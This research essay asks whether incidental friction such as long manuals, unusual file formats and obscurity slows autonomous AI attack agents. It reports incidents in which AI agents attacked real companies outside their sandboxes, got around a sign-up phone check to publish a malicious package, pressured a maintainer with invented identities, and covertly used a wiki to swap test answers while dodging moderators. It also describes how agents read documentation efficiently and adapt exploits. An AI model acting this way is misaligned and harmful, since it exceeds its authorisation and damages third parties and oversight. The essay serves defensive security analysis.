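# Can incidental friction defend systems against autonomous AI agents?

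## What is incidental friction, and how does an AI agent meet it?

In computer security, incidental friction is any feature of a system that makes an attacker's work slower or less reliable, although nobody put it there as a defense. It can come from a manual hundreds of pages long, a file format that only one vendor's software reads, a web page full of menus and scripts, or documentation in a language the attacker does not know. Such an obstacle becomes deliberate friction when somebody adds or keeps it to slow an attacker down.

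The subject matters more now because the attacker is increasingly an AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results until it finishes or runs out of budget. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces this change in penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Early language-model systems could only advise, and a person typed the commands and copied back the results. With tools, feedback and memory, later systems no longer needed a person to do this. The survey found two papers from 2023 and 37 from 2025, with another 29 by June 2026.

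An AI agent, rather than a person, may now have to get through the manual. It does not get bored, but somebody pays for every word it reads, and it receives only what another program passes to it.

### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical case, an agent has reached a building's ventilation controller, made by a small firm, and needs to know which setting governs remote access. The answer is one line on page 212 of the firm's 300-page manual.

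A language model only turns text into more text, so it cannot open the manual by itself. The software around it, called the harness, runs its tools, trims their output and manages its memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the record of the session so far. Software then splits the prompt into tokens, each a word or part of one. The model reads and writes in tokens, and providers charge by the token. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, in this case to fetch the manual. The harness fetches it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which chooses its next action.

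The agent's software can trim a fetched document before appending it to the model's context. *Web fetch tool*, the AI company Anthropic's documentation for a page-fetching tool offered with its Claude models, describes typical limits. The agent's builder can limit the number of fetches and cap the length of a fetched document, in which case the tool cuts off the excess. The tool reads only text and PDF files, and it does not support pages that a browser has to assemble by running JavaScript.

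What survives goes into the context window, the most text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the constraint as an inequality:

C ≥ S + M + T + H + R

Here C is the size of the window, S the standing instructions, M any stored memory or retrieved documents, T the descriptions of the tools, H the history of the conversation and R the room the model needs for its reply. C is fixed, while H grows with every turn, and a single long document can increase it sharply. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) therefore checks for overflow after every tool result. If the text has passed a threshold, the harness compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter summary. That summary may leave out page 212 if the page didn't look important at the time.

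### Where an obstacle can act

A long manual takes many tokens to read. Anthropic puts the text of a PDF page at 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, so a 300-page manual comes to between 450,000 and 900,000. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's largest windows hold a million tokens, which is enough for the manual, though only just at the upper estimate. Its other models have 200,000-token windows, which are too small. At the $2 per million input tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Sonnet 5, reading the manual's text once costs between $0.90 and $1.80. But the harness resends the history with each call, so if the manual stays there for twenty more calls at full price, the total rises to about $19 to $38. Providers reduce this by caching, which reuses the computation for the unchanged part of a prompt. Bolin explains that successful caching makes the cost of running the model grow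 in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. Length alone is therefore a small expense when one agent reads one manual.

Length is a greater obstacle when it causes the relevant passage to be cut off. If the harness cuts every result at 100,000 tokens, the figure in Anthropic's sample settings, the model receives only the first 33 to 67 pages, and page 212 is lost. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* reports a small informal test by rhyannonjoy in which a 5,000-token cap ended the text in the middle of the navigation menu, before the page's tutorial began.

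A large context window does not prevent this kind of loss. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that uses records of a Linux system's activity to look for the causes of faults. Over 720 runs, the agent's harness truncated 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, although the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the window. What reached the model depended on its position in the text. In the truncated results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls, while another list later in the same text reached it in 4.7%.

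An agent that can search the manual for "remote access" may find page 212 using only a few thousand tokens, without reading the rest. With the newer version of Anthropic's fetching tool, the model can write and run code that filters a document before it enters the context window. An obstacle that works against a model in one harness may therefore have almost no effect on the same model in another.

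An agent can also receive a page and misread it. For example, converting the page to text might flatten a table and put a value beside the wrong label. Long inputs add to the risk. Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls context rot. Unfamiliar material, such as a small firm's private file format, may also add to the risk, because language models perform best on inputs that resemble their training data. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) stresses this limitation even for a very capable model. Misreading can also hurt the defender, since an agent that confuses two settings may change the wrong one and stop the ventilation.

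Finally, an obstacle can use up the agent's budget of time or steps. The agent that Sehgal and colleagues studied splits its work into several subtasks, each with a turn limit. In one set of 554 subtasks, 51% stopped exactly at the limit.

The same researchers then put the faulty trimming back into a repaired harness and held everything else constant. The median number of tool calls per run rose from 53 to 68, and to 76 when they also reversed the order of the data. The agent still named the right culprit in 15 of 15 runs under either form of the fault, compared with 14 of 15 with the repaired harness. It could find the culprit from other tables, where the process stood out because it was also the busiest. On a larger recording from a real deployment, where the culprit did not stand out, the agent was right in three of six runs with the repaired harness and in none of five with the faulty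 one.

These are small numbers from one harness and one model, and none of the tasks involved an attack. They suggest that friction first causes extra work, and causes failure only if the budget runs out or there is no second route. For the ventilation controller, a second route might be a support forum or a configuration file with helpful comments.

### Friction, barriers, obscurity and deception

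Security specialists measure an obstacle by its work factor, which is the time, money or number of attempts an attacker needs to get past it. If each attempt takes an amount c of time or money and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker spends c/p on average to succeed. Friction can raise that average by increasing c or lowering p.

The cost of a single successful attempt is a poor guide to the work factor. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model searched for unknown flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, and all thousand runs together cost under $20,000. The larger sum is closer to the work factor for that flaw, though it also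 paid for several dozen other findings.

A password is a barrier, a control that is meant to hold even when the attacker knows how the system works. An attacker can study every line of the login program and still not have the password. They can try to guess it, but a long random password takes so many guesses that more money, patience or reading speed makes no practical difference.

A bloated web page falls into the other category, because anyone who gets through it has the information. Knowing in advance that the page is bloated does not remove the effort of the next reading, but a better tool might.

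Moving a service to a non-standard port is a form of obscurity, protection that depends on the attacker not knowing or not understanding how a system is built. A port is a number that tells a computer which program should receive a message. Administrators sometimes move remote login from its usual port so that casual scans miss it. An attacker has only about 65,000 ports to try, and once they find the right one, the protection is gone until somebody changes the port again. The search takes time, so obscurity usually adds some friction.

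Deception is the use of false targets or false information that a defender plants to mislead an attacker or reveal the attacker's presence. One example is a decoy file, such as a false list of passwords, which works when the attacker opens it. A manual that is ten years out of date may mislead an agent just as badly, but it is incidental friction if nobody planted it for that purpose.

Carlini and colleagues drew attention to the distinction between friction and barriers by warning that language models at scale get through tedious steps quickly. Defenses that mainly make an attack tedious "may become considerably weaker", they write, while hard barriers remain important. They were writing about protections built into software, so applying the point to long manuals requires a further inference. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* restates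 the warning without the "may", claiming that protections that only make an attack slow and painstaking fail, while real barriers hold.

Even a hard barrier can have a hole. One of the hard barriers that Carlini and colleagues name is a technique that places the core of an operating system at a random location in memory, so that an attacker does not know where to strike. They also recount how the model got past it by using a second flaw that revealed the location. A barrier still differs from friction because the attacker has to find the hole and cannot get through just by persisting with the original approach.

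### Three kinds of agent

How much an obstacle helps defenders depends on who runs the agent and what they want. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron describe agents that carry out a criminal's instruction to maximize profit and agents that attack to a government's exact specifications. A third kind of agent has no attacker behind it, but strays from a task that somebody assigned in good faith.

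An agent that works for a criminal has to earn more than it costs. Where many victims are available, friction may help by making one target less attractive than the others. But the criminal may never encounter the friction. *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, from the security firm TrustedSec, argues that the average ransomware crew wants access and gets it in easy ways, such as buying stolen login details or tricking an employee. A crew with a valid login to the ventilation controller can look at the settings menu and doesn't need page 212.

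A building manager might ask an agent to find out why the ventilation fails at night, and the agent might stray into systems it has no permission to enter. Its budget was meant for the original job, and the manager has no reason to raise it to support the intrusion. The agent may also have a permitted way to finish the job. Both give friction a better chance than it has against a determined attacker, at least in principle. But the agent is already inside the building's network with whatever access the manager gave it, and an obstacle that only slows it down gives it no indication that it should stop.

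The cost of tokens hardly matters to a well-funded state. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that states have long had the resources to find or buy unknown flaws for use against well-defended targets. A state can also hire an engineer who knows this make of controller. Friction could still matter indirectly. The agent may have orders to avoid detection, and every additional request or failed attempt leaves a trace that a defender might notice if someone is monitoring the system.

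### What "durable" has to mean

Whether friction is a durable defense therefore depends on whom it is meant to stop. The same long manual might make a straying agent give up, be irrelevant to a ransomware crew, and delay a state by an afternoon.

The usefulness of a delay also depends on the time scale. Within a single intrusion, a delay is useful if it lasts longer than the defender needs to notice and respond, so an extra hour helps an organization that monitors its network around the clock much more than one that reads its logs once a week. Over months or years, it matters whether the next model or harness still encounters the obstacle. For example, a new filter for long documents can suddenly remove most of the delay caused by a long manual, even if the manual hasn't changed.

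A fairer test of deliberate friction is to compare it with what the defender could have achieved by spending the same money and effort on a barrier, such as closing remote access to everyone without a proper login. Nearly any friction looks beneficial when the comparison is the same system without it, because it raises the work factor at least a little. Incidental friction takes no money or effort to install, but keeping it makes work harder for the technicians who service the ventilation, since they also need page 212.

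## Where has friction hindered real agents, and where did it fail?

No known incident establishes that bloated web pages, odd file formats or foreign-language manuals held up an intruding agent, and there appears to be no public first-hand account of this happening. An agent could plausibly lose hours to them. The 2026 incident reports describe agents that ran into other obstacles, including sign-up forms, logins and unfamiliar firmware.

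### An agent at a sign-up form

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the case closest to everyday friction. The company was testing its Claude models on capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a machine on a simulated network and find a piece of secret text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and in three incidents a model got into a real organization's systems.

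In one case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. The model couldn't find a free phone number, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. It then found another way to get an email address, opened the account and published the package. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

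Services ask for phone numbers partly to keep out automated accounts, so the obstacle was not purely incidental. But nobody had designed it to stop an agent searching for a flag, and like other friction it only delayed the model. The model had plenty of time to get around it. Anthropic's later, fuller assessment estimated that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic also said that a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realized that the exercise had become real. The tedium could therefore have warned a person, but it did not make the model stop.

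In the other two incidents, the agent met an obstacle and moved on to a different target. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found a real company with the same name on the internet, and attacked that company instead. An internal research model could not reach its target either, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. The failed connections protected the original targets but not the companies that the agents found next.

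The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive methods. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted limits. AISI admits that this doesn't explain everything, since some agents took unsanctioned action even when they had instructions for the intended solution. In the most serious attempt, an agent invented several identities to pressure a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the project's human maintainer refused it.

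These incidents weaken the case for using friction against straying agents, which depends on the agents having a limited budget and a permitted way to finish. Several agents in these incidents had many hours to work and, as far as they could tell, no permitted way to finish.

### Logins and settings that held

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026 on an agent that failed while working for a deliberate attacker. The attacker, a Chinese speaker, had combined DeepSeek's language model with an open-source harness called Hermes Agent and sent it orders through the messaging app Telegram. In a session on May 7, the agent picked a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations on the internet. Only one ran a vulnerable version, and it lacked the settings the attack required. The agent noted that it was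 "stuck" and that the number of exploitable installations was "probably 0".

The agent then surveyed ten families of products and settled on n8n, a program for automating office workflows, with 25,209 installations visible in China. It probed roughly 40 addresses from a sample of about 100 and found three running vulnerable versions. One of the three had the web forms the attack needed, but they all required a login. The recovered record ends after the agent scanned more than 50 further targets and found no open form on any of them.

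The login was a barrier because the agent had the attack code and worked out exactly what it was missing, but still could not supply it. An accidental obstacle can be just as firm. The owner may never have thought of the Langflow settings as a defense, but no amount of persistence would have made that attack work.

There is little sign, by contrast, that friction hindered the agent in this case. Most of the addresses it probed did not respond, which would have been tedious for a person checking them by hand. Unit 42 estimates that the agent took minutes to do target analysis that would have taken hundreds of hours manually. It gave up on Langflow partly because there were so few installations to attack, as one would expect of an attacker with many possible victims.

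The defenders deserve little credit, because the three n8n installations were running software with published flaws. Unit 42 thinks the attack failed only narrowly, since targets with weaker default settings would have been vulnerable. The attacker was also competent, and stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 systems while working by hand against other products.

A password also held in an attack on a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area of Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial control system security company Dragos, reconstructs the attack from more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. In January 2026, an unknown intruder already inside the utility's office network told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passed data between the office network and the industrial equipment. It correctly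 identified the server and judged it an important target, although nobody had told it what such a server was for and the intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems.

In this case, a real agent had to learn an unfamiliar industrial product from its vendor's documentation, like the hypothetical agent with the 300-page ventilation manual. The documentation seems to have helped the agent more than it slowed it down. Claude researched it extensively and listed likely passwords, both defaults and ones specific to the utility. It then tried them automatically on the server's login page, which asked for only a single password. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence of a breach of the control systems.

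The intruder overcame the equipment's obscurity within hours but did not get past the password. The local language doesn't appear to have slowed the intruder, who used OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data and write up the results in Spanish. Trend Micro, another security company, describes an intruder who used similar methods, with an AI agent's help, to compromise six government bodies elsewhere in Mexico between December 27, 2025 and January 4, 2026, possibly as part of the same campaign.

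### Knowledge from inside a ministry

Details specific to one organization, such as the internal shorthand a ministry's departments use for themselves or where its web server keeps its files, are a more promising obstacle than an obscure product. Outsiders can't look them up in a vendor's manual or anywhere else, and language models are unlikely to have learned them from public text.

Friction did not protect Thailand's Ministry of Finance. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko, 2026) describes files that an attacker left publicly accessible on a server in Hong Kong. The attacker was using Hermes, the same harness as in the DeepSeek case, in a mode that lets the agent run commands without human approval. Scripts on the server named the ministry's internal machines and addresses. Other files contained paths on its intranet,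 and a list of candidate passwords was built from abbreviations for its departments and programs.

A person probably supplied much of this. Hunt.io and Diachenko infer from the files that the operator knew the ministry's network in detail, but they do not establish who wrote down each name or where it came from. The agent could have collected some of it. In one of the five agent logs they recovered, the agent searched a web folder of the office of the ministry's Permanent Secretary, which held office documents, evaluation forms and personnel records going back to 2012. An agent that can list a folder can learn a department's abbreviations from the file names. Either way, not knowing these details delays an outsider only until a person or an agent first gets a look inside.

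No available evidence shows that anything stopped the agent. The intruder had reached several of the Thai finance ministry's systems, although there was no sign that data had left the network. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* adds that the ministry has not publicly acknowledged the intrusion, and nobody has determined how it began. Several of the attacker's scripts relied on default passwords, or on a default setting that accepts any login. It isn't clear that all of these scripts worked, but an attacker who writes them expects to find barriers missing, and when they are, obscure names are the only obstacle left.

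Repeated "broken pipe" errors in another of the logs do look like friction. Hunt.io and Diachenko take them to mean that the agent was producing more output than the server could process. But the same error can appear when one program is still writing a long result after the program reading it has taken the first few lines and closed. In that case the errors would be a harmless result of the agent trimming its own output.

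### What unfamiliar firmware cost

The best evidence that friction can hinder agents comes from an experiment by Forescout, a security company. Forescout already had a working attack on one model of programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs machinery, and wanted to know whether AI could adapt the attack to a similar controller from the same manufacturer, WAGO. Its researchers gave Claude the old attack, the second controller, and that controller's firmware (its built-in software). They had no source code and no debugger to watch the program run.

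These are good examples of incidental friction, because a manufacturer has commercial reasons to keep its source code private and a small device has little room for diagnostic tools. There was no barrier, because the controller had a known flaw.

Claude crashed the controller after some false starts, but taking control of it was much harder. The model pursued wrong hypotheses and analyzed unrelated code, and several sessions filled their context windows before it found the main problem. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. Neither figure includes the time of the researcher, who steered the model out of dead ends, corrected false leads and explained parts of the firmware throughout. Forescout concedes that the same person could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI.

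The researchers succeeded after making four changes at once. They expanded the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million, replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, told the model to ask for help when it was uncertain, and pointed it to the flaw's location in the firmware. The larger window probably helped, since earlier sessions had often run out of room, but it's impossible to say how much. Running the stronger model with the smaller window and the same hints would have separated the window's effect from the others.

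The effort was also uneven. Once Claude understood the main problem, it went from a harmless test to two working versions of the attack in 12 minutes. Even a failed session helped, because its notes gave the next session useful context. An estimate of the work factor that treats every attempt as a fresh start will therefore be too high for an agent that keeps notes. An attacker may not need to repeat the expensive part for other controllers of the same model with the same firmware, and so could spread the $535.74 over many victims. Friction that comes from a product's design may therefore stop working for all the product's owners at once.

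When the researchers asked Claude to extend the attack, it wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory and destroyed the device. Forescout thinks a debugger would have made failed attempts easier to diagnose, so the firmware's obscurity may have contributed to the damage. In a real plant, an attacker's agent that got this far could have wrecked the machine that the obscurity was supposed to protect.

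Forescout expects such attacks to be less attractive than easier ones for now because they are difficult and costly. It still advises owners not to dismiss a flaw in industrial equipment just because it looks hard to exploit.

### A forgotten wiki

DseWiki was an obscure German-language wiki about programming. It was 25 years old (OODA Loop, *OpenAI agent swarm exposes a blind spot in AI containment*) and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). In the early summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used it as a message board to trade answers to their test tasks. They made more than 15,000 edits (Nolan, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026).

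Anyone could edit the wiki, and its age, language and obscurity did not keep the agents out. They only needed somewhere to write, so the German articles were no obstacle. Obscurity may even have helped them, since hardly anybody was around to notice. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly only after visitors connected with OpenAI had looked at the site, so the researchers who uncovered the episode infer that the company shut the agents down.

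Other small sites did not keep agents out either. Agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, one of at least a dozen more websites they reached (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Volunteers were still finding new sites that agents had reached when Axios published *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

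### What an incident log can prove

The technology site tbreak (2026) reports that the agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on May 11 and first succeeded on May 24. These dates don't show how much friction delayed the agents. The unfamiliar site may have held them up for all thirteen days, or they may have made a few attempts, gone on to other tasks and come back.

Most incident logs don't record why an attack stopped. Unit 42's record of the DeepSeek agent ends after the last unsuccessful scan, and the team recovered only the attacker's first instruction. The agent might have continued elsewhere, or the attacker might have called it off. In the Mexican case, the password may have been strong, but the intruder had not originally been after industrial systems and may have lost interest.

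An agent's own explanation is not enough to establish why it acted as it did. In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real companies because they believed the targets were simulated, which was what the models had written in their reasoning. The company withdrew this explanation in the later assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

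To test the explanation, Anthropic changed the evidence the models saw and restarted them from chosen points in the record. Clearer signs that the situation was real made little difference to Mythos 5's actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Those signs should have stopped it if it had been acting on a belief that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized it. The internal research model had stopped in the original run when it realized that its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the realization alone is a poor explanation of why it stopped.

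The same method could show whether an obstacle matters. A researcher could restart the DeepSeek agent just before it reached the login and remove the login, or give Mythos 5 an email address at the start and measure how many hours that saved. Without such a comparison, the claim that an obstacle stopped an agent rests on judgment. That judgment is fairly reliable for the n8n login, because the attack could not work without an open form. It is much less reliable for obstacles that only take time to overcome. For those, controlled experiments that vary one obstacle and hold the task constant are better evidence than any incident.

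Published cases are also a skewed sample, because attackers who secure their own servers are largely missing from them. Unit 42 found out about the DeepSeek agent because the agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the attacker's entire workspace. Open directories revealed the Thai intrusion, and a badly secured control server revealed Trend Micro's Mexican case. Attackers who secure their servers may well be better at getting past friction too.

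Agents that gave up are also missing from the evidence. After its first search overlooked an incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. Because the company was looking for harm, an agent that quit after struggling with an unreadable manual would not have counted as an incident. Intended victims can't be relied on to notice failed attempts either, since Claude broke into three organizations and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the successful attacks.

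## How much do long pages, odd formats and foreign languages slow an agent?

Most controlled experiments on these obstacles come from people trying to improve agents. Their agents sort lists, answer questions about reports or fix software, and nobody is trying to keep them out. The results show how much an obstacle hinders reading, which is only part of how well it protects a system. CritBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks on electrical substation equipment, is an exception.

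Attackers also benefit more from a workaround that is reusable, meaning it works on the next target with little new effort. A program that extracts the relevant text from one company's bloated pages is far more useful if it also works on other companies' pages.

### Length

Much of a web page's bulk never reaches the model. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) tested 100 real queries on a pipeline like those commercial agents use, fetching the top five search results for each. For a typical query, the software processed 761 kilobytes of HTML, the code that describes a web page, and passed 7.1 kilobytes of text to the model. Loading the same pages in a full browser raised the amount processed to 18.1 megabytes. Extra menus and scripts are mostly discarded before the model reads the page, so they add very little to an attacker's work.

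The harness may also cut something useful, and agents often carry on without it. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) draws on the logs of a program that connects coding agents to seven online services and shortens any result that exceeds the agent's budget. No agent in the logs asked for the next portion of a shortened result. Each went on to its next turn, though in some cases that turn may have been a narrower search that found the missing text.

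*Platform Comparisons*, from rhyannonjoy's informal testing project, describes similar behavior in the coding tool Windsurf, which divides a document into chunks that the agent must request one at a time. Agents often read the whole document when it had fewer than about 14 chunks. At around 35 chunks their reading became patchy, and at 50 or more they only sampled the document. They often reported having read all of it.

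An agent that doesn't know it missed page 212 may conclude that the ventilation controller has no setting for remote access. That mistake would help the defender more than high reading costs would, but it depends on a flaw that harness builders know about and can fix. In *Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, no tool cuts text silently, and every response includes the page number, the total number of pages and the remaining token budget. The harness in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) caps its view of a page at, for example, 50,000 characters, marks what it removed and lets the agent request the missing part. Either fix works regardless of who wrote the document, so an attacker who adopts one can reuse it on every later target.

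Long inputs can reduce accuracy even when no information is missing. In 2023, researchers found that models used information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in between, an effect they called "lost in the middle". *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that the effect persists in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that picks from a limited set of answers. With inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three did worst when the evidence was near the middle. On another benchmark, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% for inputs of about 20,000.

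How much a long text hinders an agent depends on what the agent needs from it. *LEAPS* (2026) compares models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. As the input grew, the models recalled facts fairly consistently but got worse at tracking something that changes over the course of the text. An agent looking up one setting in a manual needs only recall, but to work out a system's present configuration from five years of maintenance logs, it has to follow every change. A long log therefore probably gives more protection than a long manual.

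#### When more text helps the agent

A longer page can even help a capable agent. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara et al., 2026) tested web agents on 330 office tasks, such as filtering lists and filling in forms. At each step the agent received the page either as full HTML (about 57,000 tokens of input) or as an accessibility tree, a compact outline of the page's buttons, links and text boxes (about 7,000 tokens). Switching from the outline to HTML raised GPT-5.1's completion rate, at high reasoning effort, from 55.8% to 73.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 52.4% to 67.0%. But it lowered the rate for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, from 46.4% to 27.6%, and for the older Llama 3.1 70B from 18.2% to 3.6%.

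The HTML included layout information, such as which elements covered others, and the stronger models appear to have used it to avoid clicking on covered elements. Given the same HTML, gpt-oss-20b more often tried to use page elements that did not exist. Because the extra text was partly useful, the experiment can't show how well GPT-5.1 would handle 50,000 tokens of junk. It suggests that length hurts weak models most, and that an attacker can avoid much of the harm by paying for a stronger one. At Claude Sonnet 5's price, the extra text would cost about 10 cents a step.

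*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to testing padding alone. Researchers gave agents tasks of increasing length, in which each step depended on earlier ones, and left the context unchanged, padded it or compressed it. With unchanged context, the odds of success fell by about 36% each time the number of steps doubled. Padding lowered the success rate but did not make it fall significantly faster as tasks grew longer. The researchers conclude that the number of dependent steps causes the decline, rather than the amount of text.

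*Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) cites a similar finding about another system, AgentFold, which reached its 100-turn limit on about a fifth of long tasks even though its context held only around 7,000 tokens. If this holds for intrusions, a manual split across forty pages, each linked only from the one before, would slow an agent more than the same text in a single file.

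#### Searching instead of reading

The simplest way to deal with a long text is to avoid reading most of it. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) stored long documents as files and let agents look through them with ordinary text-search commands. When the conversation approached a set limit, the agent summarized it and continued from the summary in a new conversation. Across seven benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher with this method than when given the whole input, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 30.9 points higher. The researchers estimate that the method cut costs by a factor of at least 4.4.

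For most questions, the agent's conversation also stayed about the same length even when the documents were many times longer. A defender who adds a hundred pages to a 300-page manual therefore adds almost nothing to the work factor for an agent that searches it.

The same method makes long tasks manageable. On six benchmarks of tasks that require many actions, frequent summarizing changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 points. Compression did more harm in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, where the odds of success fell by about 50% with each doubling of steps, compared with 36% without compression. The difference is probably due to the quality of the compression. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* warns against cutting text without regard to what the agent will need, whereas Belcak and colleagues tested agents that wrote their own summaries. Because a summary can still lose information, they suggest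 keeping a searchable record of the entire conversation.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on rented hardware has another reason to keep inputs short. Depending on the model, each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. Customers who buy tokens from a provider often pay the same price per token at any length.

Splitting the reading among several model calls also helps. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes software that gathers evidence about the programs healthcare organizations use. It gives each call one narrow task and cuts web pages at 20,000 characters. A model wrongly spliced together 6% of its quotations when reporting a single fact, compared with 15% when reporting four to seven facts at once.

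If many pages share a layout, an agent can write a parser, a short program that extracts the same part of each page, but a parser built for one site may fail on the next. A more general option is to trim the HTML, but *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) found that doing this without hurting performance takes either a lot of computation or tuning to a particular kind of site. Even so, developers with legitimate uses in mind keep making agents more efficient at reading pages. *Region4Web* (2026), which presents one such method, acknowledges that this efficiency also makes large-scale scraping and automated abuse easier.

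### Format

An agent can search a document only if its tools can turn the document into text. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes web agents that read a page's code, agents that read its accessibility tree and agents that look at screenshots. An agent that uses screenshots may have to scroll to find a button that another agent finds immediately in the code, while an agent that reads text gets little from a page that draws its contents as pixels. At least 39% of the 500 pages sampled in *Semantics Delivery Network* lost more than half their text when the tool that fetched them did not run JavaScript. In all these cases, an agent with a different tool can get the information, so an attacker may only have to switch tools.

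Some agents are slow to switch methods. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Friction Note*, also from rhyannonjoy's project, describes tests in which OpenAI's Codex had to fetch and measure web pages. On a page that its web tool could not fully display, GPT-5.2 at the highest reasoning setting spent 48 minutes and made 113 searches, repeatedly measuring the same fragment. Other agents given the same page opened a browser or downloaded the file directly. In another test, GPT-5.4 Mini tried to use a browser for a plain text file because the file contained HTML tags. The attempt failed after using 63,000 tokens, and a direct download then retrieved the file, which was only 6,024 characters long.

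A 48-minute delay could give a defender time to respond, but the same page barely delayed other agents, and an attacker can run several agents at once.

#### A substation's protocols

Industrial equipment is harder for agents to work with, because many devices exchange binary messages with little readable text. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five models on 81 tasks involving IEC 61850, an international standard for communication in digital substations. Of these tasks, 30 used configuration files, 30 used recorded network traffic, and 21 required the agent to interact with a simulated device.

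The researchers first had the agents work mainly through a general command line. They then added CritLayer, a set of ready-made functions for handling the substation's protocols. These are the success rates without and with it:

| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live device |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% → 94.7% | 85.0% → 93.3% | 60.1% → 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% → 96.9% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 25.5% → 82.4% |
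| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% → 97.4% | 75.0% → 86.7% | 31.2% → 82.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% → 96.1% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 48.3% → 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% → 79.1% | 23.3% → 33.3% | 39.9% → 57.2% |

GPT-5.1 already knew the standard well enough to read the configuration files, which are structured text. It struggled to turn that knowledge into correct messages to a live device, and the new tools removed nearly all of that difficulty. The weakest model, GPT-5 nano, gained less on the live tasks, so good tools only partly make up for a lack of ability. The overall averages in the paper's text are lower than those its table implies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both sets show a large improvement.

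The unfamiliar format caused failures more than it added time or expense. MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.5 often got stuck in loops when a tool returned unfamiliar binary data or failed without an error message. MiniMax used a median of 57,400 tokens per run, compared with 17,400 for GPT-5.1, but its median run took only 63 seconds, and no model's median cost was above about three cents.

If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Qwen3.5 would need about four attempts per success at its 25.5% success rate, and 1.2 with CritLayer. On a real substation, the extra failures without CritLayer could also reveal the attacker.

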